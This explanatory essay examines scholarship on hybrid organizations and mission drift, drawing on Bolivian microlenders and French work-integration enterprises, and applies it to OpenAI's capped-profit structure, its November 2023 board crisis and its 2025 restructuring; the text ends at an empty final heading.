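# Hybrid organizations, mission drift and OpenAI's nonprofit and capped-profit structure

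## What is a hybrid organization, and why does its mission drift?

A hybrid organization combines the aims and practices of a charity with those of a business at its core. The kind scholars have studied most is the social enterprise, which pursues a social mission and earns revenue by selling goods or services. Examples include lenders to the poor, fair-trade retailers and bakeries that train low-income immigrants. Cooperatives, hospitals and universities have combined the two models for centuries. Organization scholars ask why some hybrids keep their social mission while others lose it, and they can now test their answers on a much larger case, OpenAI. This AI developer began as a nonprofit, took in investors' money and remains under a nonprofit's control.

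A hybrid organization combines a business and a charity, and both are central to it. A manufacturer with a grant-making foundation isn't a hybrid, and neither is a museum with a gift shop, because in each case the second activity is only an addition to the first. Julie Battilana, who teaches at Harvard and has written or co-written much of the research on hybrids, explains in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (2018) that founders usually set up a social enterprise to pursue social and financial goals from the start, with the social goal at least as important as profit. The term "social enterprise" is also used more loosely. In Devex's *Research finds rising numbers of 'hybrid organizations' across sectors*, she says that some "social enterprises" operate like ordinary firms or charities, and that only those combining the two count as hybrids.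 She and Matthew Lee found that plans for such hybrids were becoming more common. They studied about 3,500 applicants to Echoing Green, a US nonprofit that supports new social entrepreneurs, and the share who planned to earn at least part of their income rose from about 37 percent in 2006 to about 46 percent in 2011.

Scholars describe the two sides of a hybrid as institutional logics, which are shared sets of beliefs and rules about what an organization is for and how it should act. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, borrow a fuller definition that includes "material practices", so a logic covers how people set pay and keep accounts as well as what they believe. The market and social-welfare logics use different tests for a loan to a street trader, though many loans pass both. Under the market logic, the loan is an asset, and it is good if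 the trader repays it with enough interest to cover the lender's costs. Under the social-welfare logic, the loan is a form of help, and it is good if the trader ends up better off.

Avante, a Brazilian company that makes small loans, had to choose between its financial and social goals when more borrowers defaulted than it had expected. Raising interest rates would protect profit but hurt the people the company existed to help, while holding rates would mean accepting lower profit. Its managers held rates. They also expected new mobile technology to raise profitability within months, and Battilana reports that they were right. Avante is a fairly mild case because its managers had a plausible way to earn the money back. The decision would have been harder for a lender without one, or with impatient investors.

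Mission drift is the loss of an organization's social purpose as it pursues revenue, growth or survival. A lender drifts when it repeatedly raises rates and seeks better-off customers, and its poor borrowers drop out. A single rate increase is not drift, because the lender may need it to stay solvent. Wolf and Mair note that a hybrid can also drift the other way, toward a charity that cannot cover its costs, but most of the research concerns the loss of the social mission. The worry long predates research on social enterprises, and Battilana traces it to the sociologists Max Weber and Philip Selznick. In 1957, Selznick warned leaders about a "cult of efficiency".

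An organization with good intentions can still drift from its mission. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, points to heavy dependence on one provider of resources and to the competing demands of business and charity. A hybrid that depends on one investor's money has trouble refusing what that investor wants, and members who must meet both business and charitable demands may gradually favor one. Wolf and Mair add growth and restructuring, which can upset a balance that held while the organization was small.

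### Two Bolivian lenders

Microfinance, or lending small sums to poor entrepreneurs, began as nonprofit work. In 1992 the Bolivian lender BancoSol became one of the first to do this work as a regulated commercial company, because a nonprofit could not keep up with the demand for loans. Caja Los Andes followed three years later. Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building sustainable hybrid organizations*, compared the two lenders to learn how a new type of hybrid can stay hybrid when it has no model to copy.

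BancoSol needed staff who understood credit and staff who understood poverty, so it hired bankers and social workers and planned to train them to work together. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers", as Battilana, Lee and two co-authors recounted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2012. But the former social workers cared most about getting loans to poor entrepreneurs, and the former bankers about repayment and interest. Ruvinsky's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes politically radical social workers who found themselves in a bank and white-collar bankers who had to hold meetings in a crowded public market. The conversion failed, and the two groups came to resent each other and fought so much that the bank could hardly operate.

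Los Andes learned from this and hired university graduates with almost no work experience, whom Battilana calls "blank slates". It trained them as loan officers, on the theory that people who had never been bankers or social workers would find it easier to accept a job that combined the two roles. The same employees, in the same units, were responsible for both the commercial and the social side of the work. The company paid loan officers according to the number and quality of their loans, and chose its quality criteria to keep the social mission first. This approach slowed growth in the early years but proved more durable, and BancoSol later moved its own hiring and training closer to it.

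Battilana and Dorado explain the difference through identity. Suppose a loan officer thinks of herself as a banker. The other former bankers are her natural allies, and by her professional standards the social worker at the next desk is doing the job badly. A dispute over one borrower then easily becomes a dispute between two camps. If both officers think of themselves as microfinance loan officers, they may still disagree about the borrower, but the next dispute need not divide the staff along the same line. According to a summary of *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* by the microfinance library FinDev Gateway, a common identity prevents the formation of subgroups that could make the combination of logics untenable. The identity must also balance the two logics, since a staff united around profit alone would avoid factions but lose the social mission.

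The paper calls hiring and socialization the crucial early levers for building such an identity. Socialization here means the training and daily contact through which recruits absorb an organization's values. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article describes a trade-off in hiring. If everyone comes from one sector, conflict is less likely but drift is more likely, because people slip back into the habits of their earlier work. A mixed staff can balance the two goals better, but risks a fight like BancoSol's.

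Two lenders in one country are weak evidence for a general rule. They differed in more than hiring, since Los Andes started later and could avoid mistakes BancoSol had already made. *Banco Solidario SA la estrategia de recuperacion 2000 2004* (2005), a Spanish-language case study, attributes BancoSol's poor performance by mid-2000 to both external and internal factors, and reports that the bank was rated the best institution in Bolivia's financial system in 2004. Hiring policy alone is unlikely to explain such large swings in performance.

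The comparison is also better evidence about conflict than about drift. BancoSol's average loan grew, which can be a sign that a microlender is leaving the poor behind. *BancoSol el reto del crecimiento en organizaciones de microfinanzas* (1996) examined the reasons for the growth and concluded that the bank had not drifted, because it still concentrated on small loans to very small businesses. On that evidence, BancoSol's mission could survive even while its staff fought bitterly. Staff conflict and mission drift can each occur without the other.

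Later research supports the emphasis on a shared culture more than it supports hiring beginners. Beginners suit entry-level jobs, but an organization that needs experienced specialists cannot staff itself that way. Battilana's review describes Besharov's study of a US natural-foods chain that employed both idealists and commercially minded workers. Managers who already held both sets of values eased the tension between them. *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) reports that, among 14 nonprofit microfinance organizations, the successful ones explicitly ranked their goals and built their identity and culture on that ranking. This differs slightly from balancing the goals, because staff who know which goal ranks higher can use the ranking to settle disputes.

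### From the staff to the board

*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) shifts the focus from the loan officers in the Bolivian comparison to the people who direct and oversee a hybrid. This conceptual paper defines types of hybrid and analyzes the problems each type faces. It does not test its conclusions, so they are hypotheses.

The argument distinguishes two ideal types. In an integrated hybrid, the customers are also the beneficiaries, and the same activity advances the mission and earns revenue, as when a microlender makes a loan. In a differentiated hybrid, the customers and beneficiaries are different people, and the commercial and social activities are separate. For example, Mobile School, a Belgian nonprofit, brings teaching materials to street children who cannot pay for them, so its founder started Streetwize, a consulting business whose income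 supports the school. Real organizations do not always fit one type. Battilana treats businesses that hire and train unemployed people as differentiated, because shoppers buy what the trainees make, whereas Wolf and Mair call them integrated, because the same work produces the goods and the training.

Drift takes a different form in each type. According to *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*, Maretich's trade-press summary of the paper, managers of a differentiated hybrid may face financial pressure to put customers first, for example by spending new revenue on expanding the business instead of on the beneficiaries. In an integrated hybrid, the product itself can stop doing good if it no longer reaches the people it was for or costs more than they can afford. Sales figures would not reveal this, since a lender that moves to richer borrowers may well grow faster.

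Hybrids also have to account for both financial and social performance. Finance has standard measures, such as return on assets, that a board can compare across years and firms. Social results have few equivalents, and their causes are often unclear. In Maretich's summary, differentiated hybrids track how much their commercial work contributes to their social work, while integrated hybrids monitor how staff sell, checking whether they approach the intended clients and whether the product leaves those clients worse off. In an example from Battilana's review, Digital Data Divide, a Cambodian outsourcing company, counted the disadvantaged people it hired and the staff who moved on to other jobs, and it appointed a full-time social mission director. Board members at one point realized from the figures that the company had missed its social goals, and they renewed their attention to those goals.

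Ebrahim and colleagues then discuss accountability to several principals, the parties on whose behalf managers act and to whom they must answer. An ordinary company answers mainly to its shareholders, but a hybrid answers to investors or donors as well as beneficiaries, and these parties have unequal power. Wolf and Mair, drawing on the 2014 paper, observe that dissatisfied investors can often withdraw their money. Beneficiaries often have no alternative and little say in decisions. Managers who respond to whoever can hurt the organization most will therefore tend to favor investors, even if they all still believe in the mission.

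The older legal forms make founders choose between a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares, and a company, which can but faces pressure toward profit from competition and its directors' legal duties. Some founders create both. Embrace, which developed a cheap incubator for premature babies, began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company to raise more capital, with the nonprofit holding equity that lets it control the business. Legislators have also created new forms. An American benefit corporation must consider a designated social purpose alongside its finances. A British community interest company locks up its assets for the benefit of the community and may pay investors only capped dividends.

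Ebrahim and colleagues see both potential and limits in these forms. Some of the limits seem to follow from the rules. A duty to consider a purpose does not specify how much weight to give it, and a cap on dividends restricts what investors can take out but still lets managers decide whom to serve and what to charge. Wolf and Mair report that, in practice, some social enterprises respond to legal requirements with a compliance routine that can crowd out strategy, and some for-profit ones add a nonprofit arm mainly to signal good intentions.

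Someone must still decide, case by case, how much profit to give up and which principal to disappoint. Ebrahim and colleagues argue that the board is central to these decisions and a main defense against mission drift, because it can rank conflicting objectives and align the interests of the parties that hold them.

Johanna Mair, a co-author of the 2014 paper, has since doubted how much boards can do to prevent mission drift. She and Wolf argue that boards and legal forms work passively, and they propose that leaders also build active commitment to the mission through a clear purpose and a series of small wins. Their argument is theoretical too, but they cite studies in which few social enterprises had boards that drew on a wide range of interested parties, and beneficiaries rarely held seats. Diverse boards could also bring tension and conflict. Battilana's own 2018 review still listed whether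 and how boards help as a question for future research.

### Evidence from work-integration enterprises

Two later studies looked at work-integration social enterprises, which hire long-term unemployed people, train them and sell what they produce. Trainees have to divide limited time between production work, which brings in revenue and teaches them a trade, and meetings with social workers, which may solve a housing problem or produce a CV. They need both, and the staff responsible for each activity can end up working against each other.

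In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) combined panel data on French enterprises from 2003 to 2007 with a comparison of individual cases. They report that "social imprinting", a founding emphasis on the social mission, was associated with lower economic productivity. They then used the cases to examine how enterprises with strong social imprinting could limit the loss of productivity. One effective approach was to give social and commercial work to separate groups and create "spaces of negotiation", where social workers and production supervisors met to discuss trade-offs until they agreed. Battilana's review adds that the enterprises that sustained high social and financial performance maintained these spaces.

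This result qualifies the lesson from Bolivia. A hybrid does not have to make its staff alike, because specialists with different loyalties can work together if they meet regularly to settle their differences. However, the evidence that these meetings help comes from the case comparison and is weaker than panel evidence would be. Enterprises that were already doing well may have found it easier to keep their staff talking.

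Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2023), in *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance*, followed five work-integration enterprises over time to learn what keeps a board attentive to several goals at once. All five had board members from different institutional backgrounds. In their account, such boards need both a protective structure and what they call relational leadership. The protective structure is a set of rules that guarantee seats for representatives of each institutional logic and prevent shifts in the board's composition. Relational leadership means narrowing the gap in outlook and feeling between board members from different backgrounds, and keeping the board and senior managers informed and aligned when they make decisions. Boards need this leadership as well as the guaranteed seats because a board can represent every interest and still be distracted by internal quarrels.

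Five enterprises of one kind can suggest such a model but cannot show how often it works. All five already had diverse boards, so the study provides little evidence about enterprises without them. Battilana co-wrote the Bolivian comparison, the 2014 paper and both of these studies, so much of the theory and its support comes from one circle of researchers.

### What the theory predicts

Taken together, these works imply that drift should be more likely when:

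- the organization depends heavily on one provider of money or other resources;
- investors can leave, while beneficiaries have neither an exit nor a vote;
- it grows or restructures quickly;
- it recruits mostly from business and does little to pass on the social mission;
- its leaders measure financial results closely and social results loosely.

They imply that drift should be less likely when:

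- hiring, training and pay build a common identity that includes both goals;
- staff with different priorities have a regular place to negotiate trade-offs;
- the board tracks social performance and acts on what it learns;
- rules protect the seats of both logics on the board, and its leaders maintain trust among members and with senior managers;
- a suitable legal form backs up these practices, without having to replace them.

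The theory also predicts that people from both backgrounds will split into factions if they have no common identity and no way to settle disputes. The organization may then stop functioning before its mission has drifted at all.

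## Does the theory explain the board crisis of November 2023?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he had his job back five days later. Scholars of hybrid organizations soon read the episode as a clash between mission and money. Their theory explains fairly well why the board lost, but is less helpful in explaining why it fired him.

### The capped-profit company

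OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes, and called it a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial return. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

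The cap limited what each investor could receive, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment. In an example from TechCrunch (2019), an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion, but if it earned $400 million, the investor would keep everything. Below the cap, investors gained from each extra dollar of profit just as ordinary shareholders do, so the cap did little to weaken the profit motive unless OpenAI was enormously successful.

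The 100-fold cap applied only to that first round, which included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, notes that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. A cap of eight would limit the return on a $10 million investment to $80 million. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps.

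Greg Brockman, then the chairman, told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it, and Hoffman himself was a director in 2019. The usual claim that investors had no right to board seats was therefore not quite true at the start. By November 2023, neither Microsoft nor Hoffman had a seat.

### Five days in November

The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a policy research center at Georgetown University. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independents voted to fire Altman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Brockman was not at the meeting. The board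 removed him as chairman, and he quit the company that day. The board said in OpenAI's announcement (2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples.

Investors and employees pressed for Altman's return. On Sunday the directors refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, after apologizing for his part in the firing.

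OpenAI announced an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### The duties of a nonprofit board

Alnoor Ebrahim, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on the governance of social enterprises, analyzed the crisis soon afterwards in an article on Tufts University's Digital Planet site. He judges the board by the three main duties of nonprofit directors: obedience, which means serving the organization's mission; care, which means making decisions diligently; and loyalty, which means avoiding or dealing with conflicts of interest. In his view, the board appeared to be exercising the duty of obedience when it fired Altman, because the main task of a hybrid's board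 is to prevent mission drift.

In discussing the duty of care, Ebrahim considers it reasonable for the board to have asked whether OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with sufficient guardrails. Testimony at a spring 2026 trial suggests that the directors had no chance to ask before the release. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a report that Toner first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

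The firing also raises a question of care, because a board can be faithful to its mission and still carry out a decision badly. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. OpenAI's summary of the review criticizes the old board for acting quickly, giving key stakeholders no notice, making no full inquiry and not letting Altman respond to the directors' concerns.

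On loyalty, Ebrahim points out that half the directors were paid executives of the organization they oversaw. The three independent directors all voted to fire Altman, while all the executives ultimately backed him, though Sutskever had at first opposed him. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled a 52-page document for the board. His conflict of interest is consistent with his later support for Altman but not with his initial opposition. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026) reports his testimony that he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also had a large stake in the company, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and either motive would have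 led him to sign.

### Factions on the board

Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay offered a different reading in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2024. They argue that a hybrid's board needs some members with social experience and others with commercial experience, but that such boards often split into two camps along that line. They cite OpenAI's crisis as an example of the conflict that can follow. They recommend a board leader who keeps the camps talking to each other and to senior managers. The study of five French boards that Battilana and Pache co-wrote reached the same conclusion.

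Their main example is Pierre Choux, who chaired IDEES, a French work-integration enterprise in the temporary-work industry. Its structure was like OpenAI's. Choux met directors individually between board meetings and told them how the enterprise was doing socially and commercially. When they disagreed, he explained each group's view to the other and argued for both. The directors regularly had dinner together after meetings. Choux also invited senior managers to present strategic projects to the board, and he went through the board's minutes with the executive team.

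OpenAI's chairman, Brockman, was badly placed to do the same because he was a senior executive of the company he was overseeing. He was also close enough to one side of the dispute that the board removed him as chairman when it removed Altman as CEO. This supports the essay's argument, although the essay does not discuss his role.

The idea of two camps fits the crisis less well. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who described a cultural divide, with Altman and Brockman favoring commercialization and Sutskever and his allies favoring the nonprofit mission. But D'Angelo ran a technology company and McCauley was an entrepreneur, and both voted with Toner, the policy researcher. If the board had split by professional background, at least one of them should have sided with Altman.

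The decisive conflict was between the board and the people it needed to run the company, not within the board. The four directors had a majority and won their vote, but they lost over the next few days because almost the entire staff opposed them and OpenAI's biggest backer had offered the staff new jobs.

Choux's contact with managers is therefore more relevant than his diplomacy among directors. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had not expected the firing to destabilize the company. According to Brockman, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only member of the management team who knew of it in advance. A chair who met regularly with management might have warned the board how the executives and their staff would react.

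Even a good go-between needs honest information, though, and the directors complained that they were not getting it. According to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial, McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but needed its leaders to keep the board informed. She said that the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive told them. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever said he sent his document only to the independent directors because he expected interference if Altman learned of their discussions. Regular dinners would probably not have repaired this loss of trust.

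### A staff with equity

Battilana and Dorado (2010) compared hiring and socialization at two Bolivian lenders, and their findings may help explain the staff revolt at OpenAI. This is an inference, since they have not applied the findings to OpenAI themselves.

Unlike BancoSol's employees, who fought one another, OpenAI's acted almost as one, so they evidently had a strong common identity. According to the 2010 paper, that identity must also balance the two logics, and OpenAI's methods for achieving this balance look weak. In 2019 its employment paperwork began with big purple boxes stating that the mission took priority, but signing such a document is minor compared with the training that Los Andes gave its recruits. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees in 2019, so most of the 770 who worked at OpenAI in November 2023 must have joined later. The early staff had joined a laboratory that was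 "focusing exclusively" on new technology and not on products. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that while she was there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. OpenAI could not easily have hired beginners as Los Andes did, because it was competing for experienced researchers, the best of whom could command seven-figure salaries.

Yet the employees did not reject the mission, at least in words. In the letter, which *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces, they accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If that report is accurate, the directors saw the company as a means to the mission and thought they could give up the company if necessary.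 The employees treated the company and the mission as inseparable. The Bolivian comparison helps little with this dispute because it dealt with conflict among employees, not between employees and the board.

Another explanation is financial. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that their own decision will not change the result. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the profitable policy before a bidder can.

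OpenAI was private and had no such base of small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", who have a large financial interest in a company and also supply it with something essential. Employees paid only a salary usually want a stable employer, but those who also hold equity have more reason to favor a risky strategy that could multiply the value of their shares. OpenAI had shielded its board from shareholders, but it had given stakes in future profits to its scarce researchers and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. Both had far more leverage than ordinary shareholders. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

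Employees had large sums at stake. After the board fired Altman, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Once he was back, employees could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee named Achiam testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), although it may have been worth much less in 2023.

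These figures show that employees had a motive, but not that they acted on it, and the Harvard Law Review chapter concedes that it "can only speculate". Some employees may have feared for their colleagues or their research, and others may have signed because everyone around them had. Staff also pressed Sutskever to change sides. Comparing how employees with large and small stakes behaved would provide better evidence, but 97 percent signed, so there were few holdouts to compare.

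The superstakeholder argument nevertheless explains why directors with full legal authority had so little power, which the other two readings do not. Ebrahim and his colleagues had warned of unequal power in 2014, but in most social enterprises it is the investors who can threaten to leave. At OpenAI the employees could make that threat, and Microsoft's offer of jobs meant they would not be out of work if they left.

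The board's talks with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, show the same gap between authority and power. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing. After firing Altman, the remaining directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. No shareholders could vote the directors out for considering this, but a merger would have achieved little if OpenAI's employees had already gone to Microsoft.

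*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests tying employees' share awards to safety results. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, as social performance is for hybrids, and that some dangers may appear long after the usual three-year award period.

### Candor or mission?

These readings all start from a tension between mission and profit. The directors gave a different reason, and most of the later evidence supports them. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, but found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The review was not fully independent, because the committee that commissioned it belonged to a board formed under the deal that brought Altman back.

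Former insiders gave a similar account under oath in 2026. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said two senior managers had complained to the board about him. Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Murati said she was concerned about "Sam creating chaos" by telling different people opposite things, not about safety.

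Altman denied the charge. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Two of the witnesses, Murati and Sutskever, also had a competing interest because they had founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Musk lost the case, but the testimony remains the fullest account of the directors' reasons.

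Questions of candor and safety partly overlapped. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that, according to Murati's testimony, Altman falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, and Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The directors needed honest answers about safety, among other subjects, to protect the mission, but ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) goes too far in stating that the board fired Altman "due to safety concerns".

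The theory can accommodate the crisis. In Pache, Battilana and Spencer's model of hybrid governance, someone must keep the board and senior managers informed and aligned, and at OpenAI nobody managed to. But almost any falling-out between a board and a chief executive would count as such a failure. Boards of ordinary companies also fire executives they do not trust, so the firing alone is weak evidence for a theory about hybrids.

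The reversal is better evidence, because it depended on who held equity and who could leave. People could support it without deciding that the directors had been wrong about Altman. Murati had complained of his deceptions, yet she supported his return. She testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

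## Was the later restructuring mission drift?

On October 28, 2025, less than two years after the board crisis, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap on its investors' profits and turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint those directors. Ebrahim, who had seen the 2023 firing as an attempt to protect the mission, thinks the board has since abandoned its mission of safety. OpenAI says its mission has not changed. The best evidence of drift is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Ebrahim also cites the shortened mission statement and the Foundation's minority stake, which are weaker evidence.

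### From capped profits to ordinary shares

The pressure came from investors. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company with no caps on profits, according to Ebrahim's February 2026 essay, *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. The theory predicts this sort of pressure on a hybrid that depends on outside capital.

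That December, OpenAI (2024) proposed ending the cap and having a public benefit corporation run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. That restriction had been deliberate, since investors had agreed in 2019 that the Charter came first.

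The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states and pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still dropped the cap on profits. Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one company might dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. With many companies competing, he preferred "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

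When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. OpenAI has not published the later caps, so outsiders cannot say what the claim was worth. To illustrate the trade with invented numbers, suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $500 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received little under the old rules, but its 26 percent stake would now bring in $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit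 would have received $1.5 trillion under the old rules, compared with $520 billion now, plus whatever the warrant added. The Foundation is therefore better off under the new terms unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for.

### What the states required

Both states allowed the restructuring on similar conditions. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the company.

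OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but may not serve on that board. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

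Four critics of the original plan, one of them a former OpenAI employee, compared the old structure, the plan and the outcome in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They consider the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the plan.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the whole company | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
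| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, plus the warrant |

OpenAI's main defense is that donations could never pay for the mission. By its own account, it raised $137 million in cash donations as a pure nonprofit, but in 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion. By 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions. In *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?*, a May 2026 interview in Tufts Now, Ebrahim accepts that private capital can be a reasonable way to pursue a social purpose at scale, provided that good governance puts purpose ahead of profit, so his disagreement with OpenAI is about the safeguards.

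### The mission's wording

US charities state their mission each year in a public tax return. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* gives the mission only as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That return carries Altman's name and is dated November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. Ebrahim reads the change as a signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He told Tufts Now that the new wording makes the mission effectively meaningless.

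The history of the wording weakens his reading. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the returns from 2016 onward and found that OpenAI added the word "safely" only in 2022, although earlier versions had mentioned safe AI. OpenAI says it had already adopted the shorter mission in 2019 and planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. In the 2024 return, OpenAI still referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity" when it described the year's work.

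The mission line in a tax return is also only one legal statement of the mission. California's agreement refers to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

Ebrahim still has a point about accountability. Directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, so a short statement that omits safety gives them, and anyone trying to hold them to the mission, less to rely on. The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more revealing. The phrase had been in every return since 2016, and OpenAI kept it for years after taking investors' money. Removing it made the statement more accurate, which suggests OpenAI's purpose had begun to change well before the wording did.

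### Ownership and control

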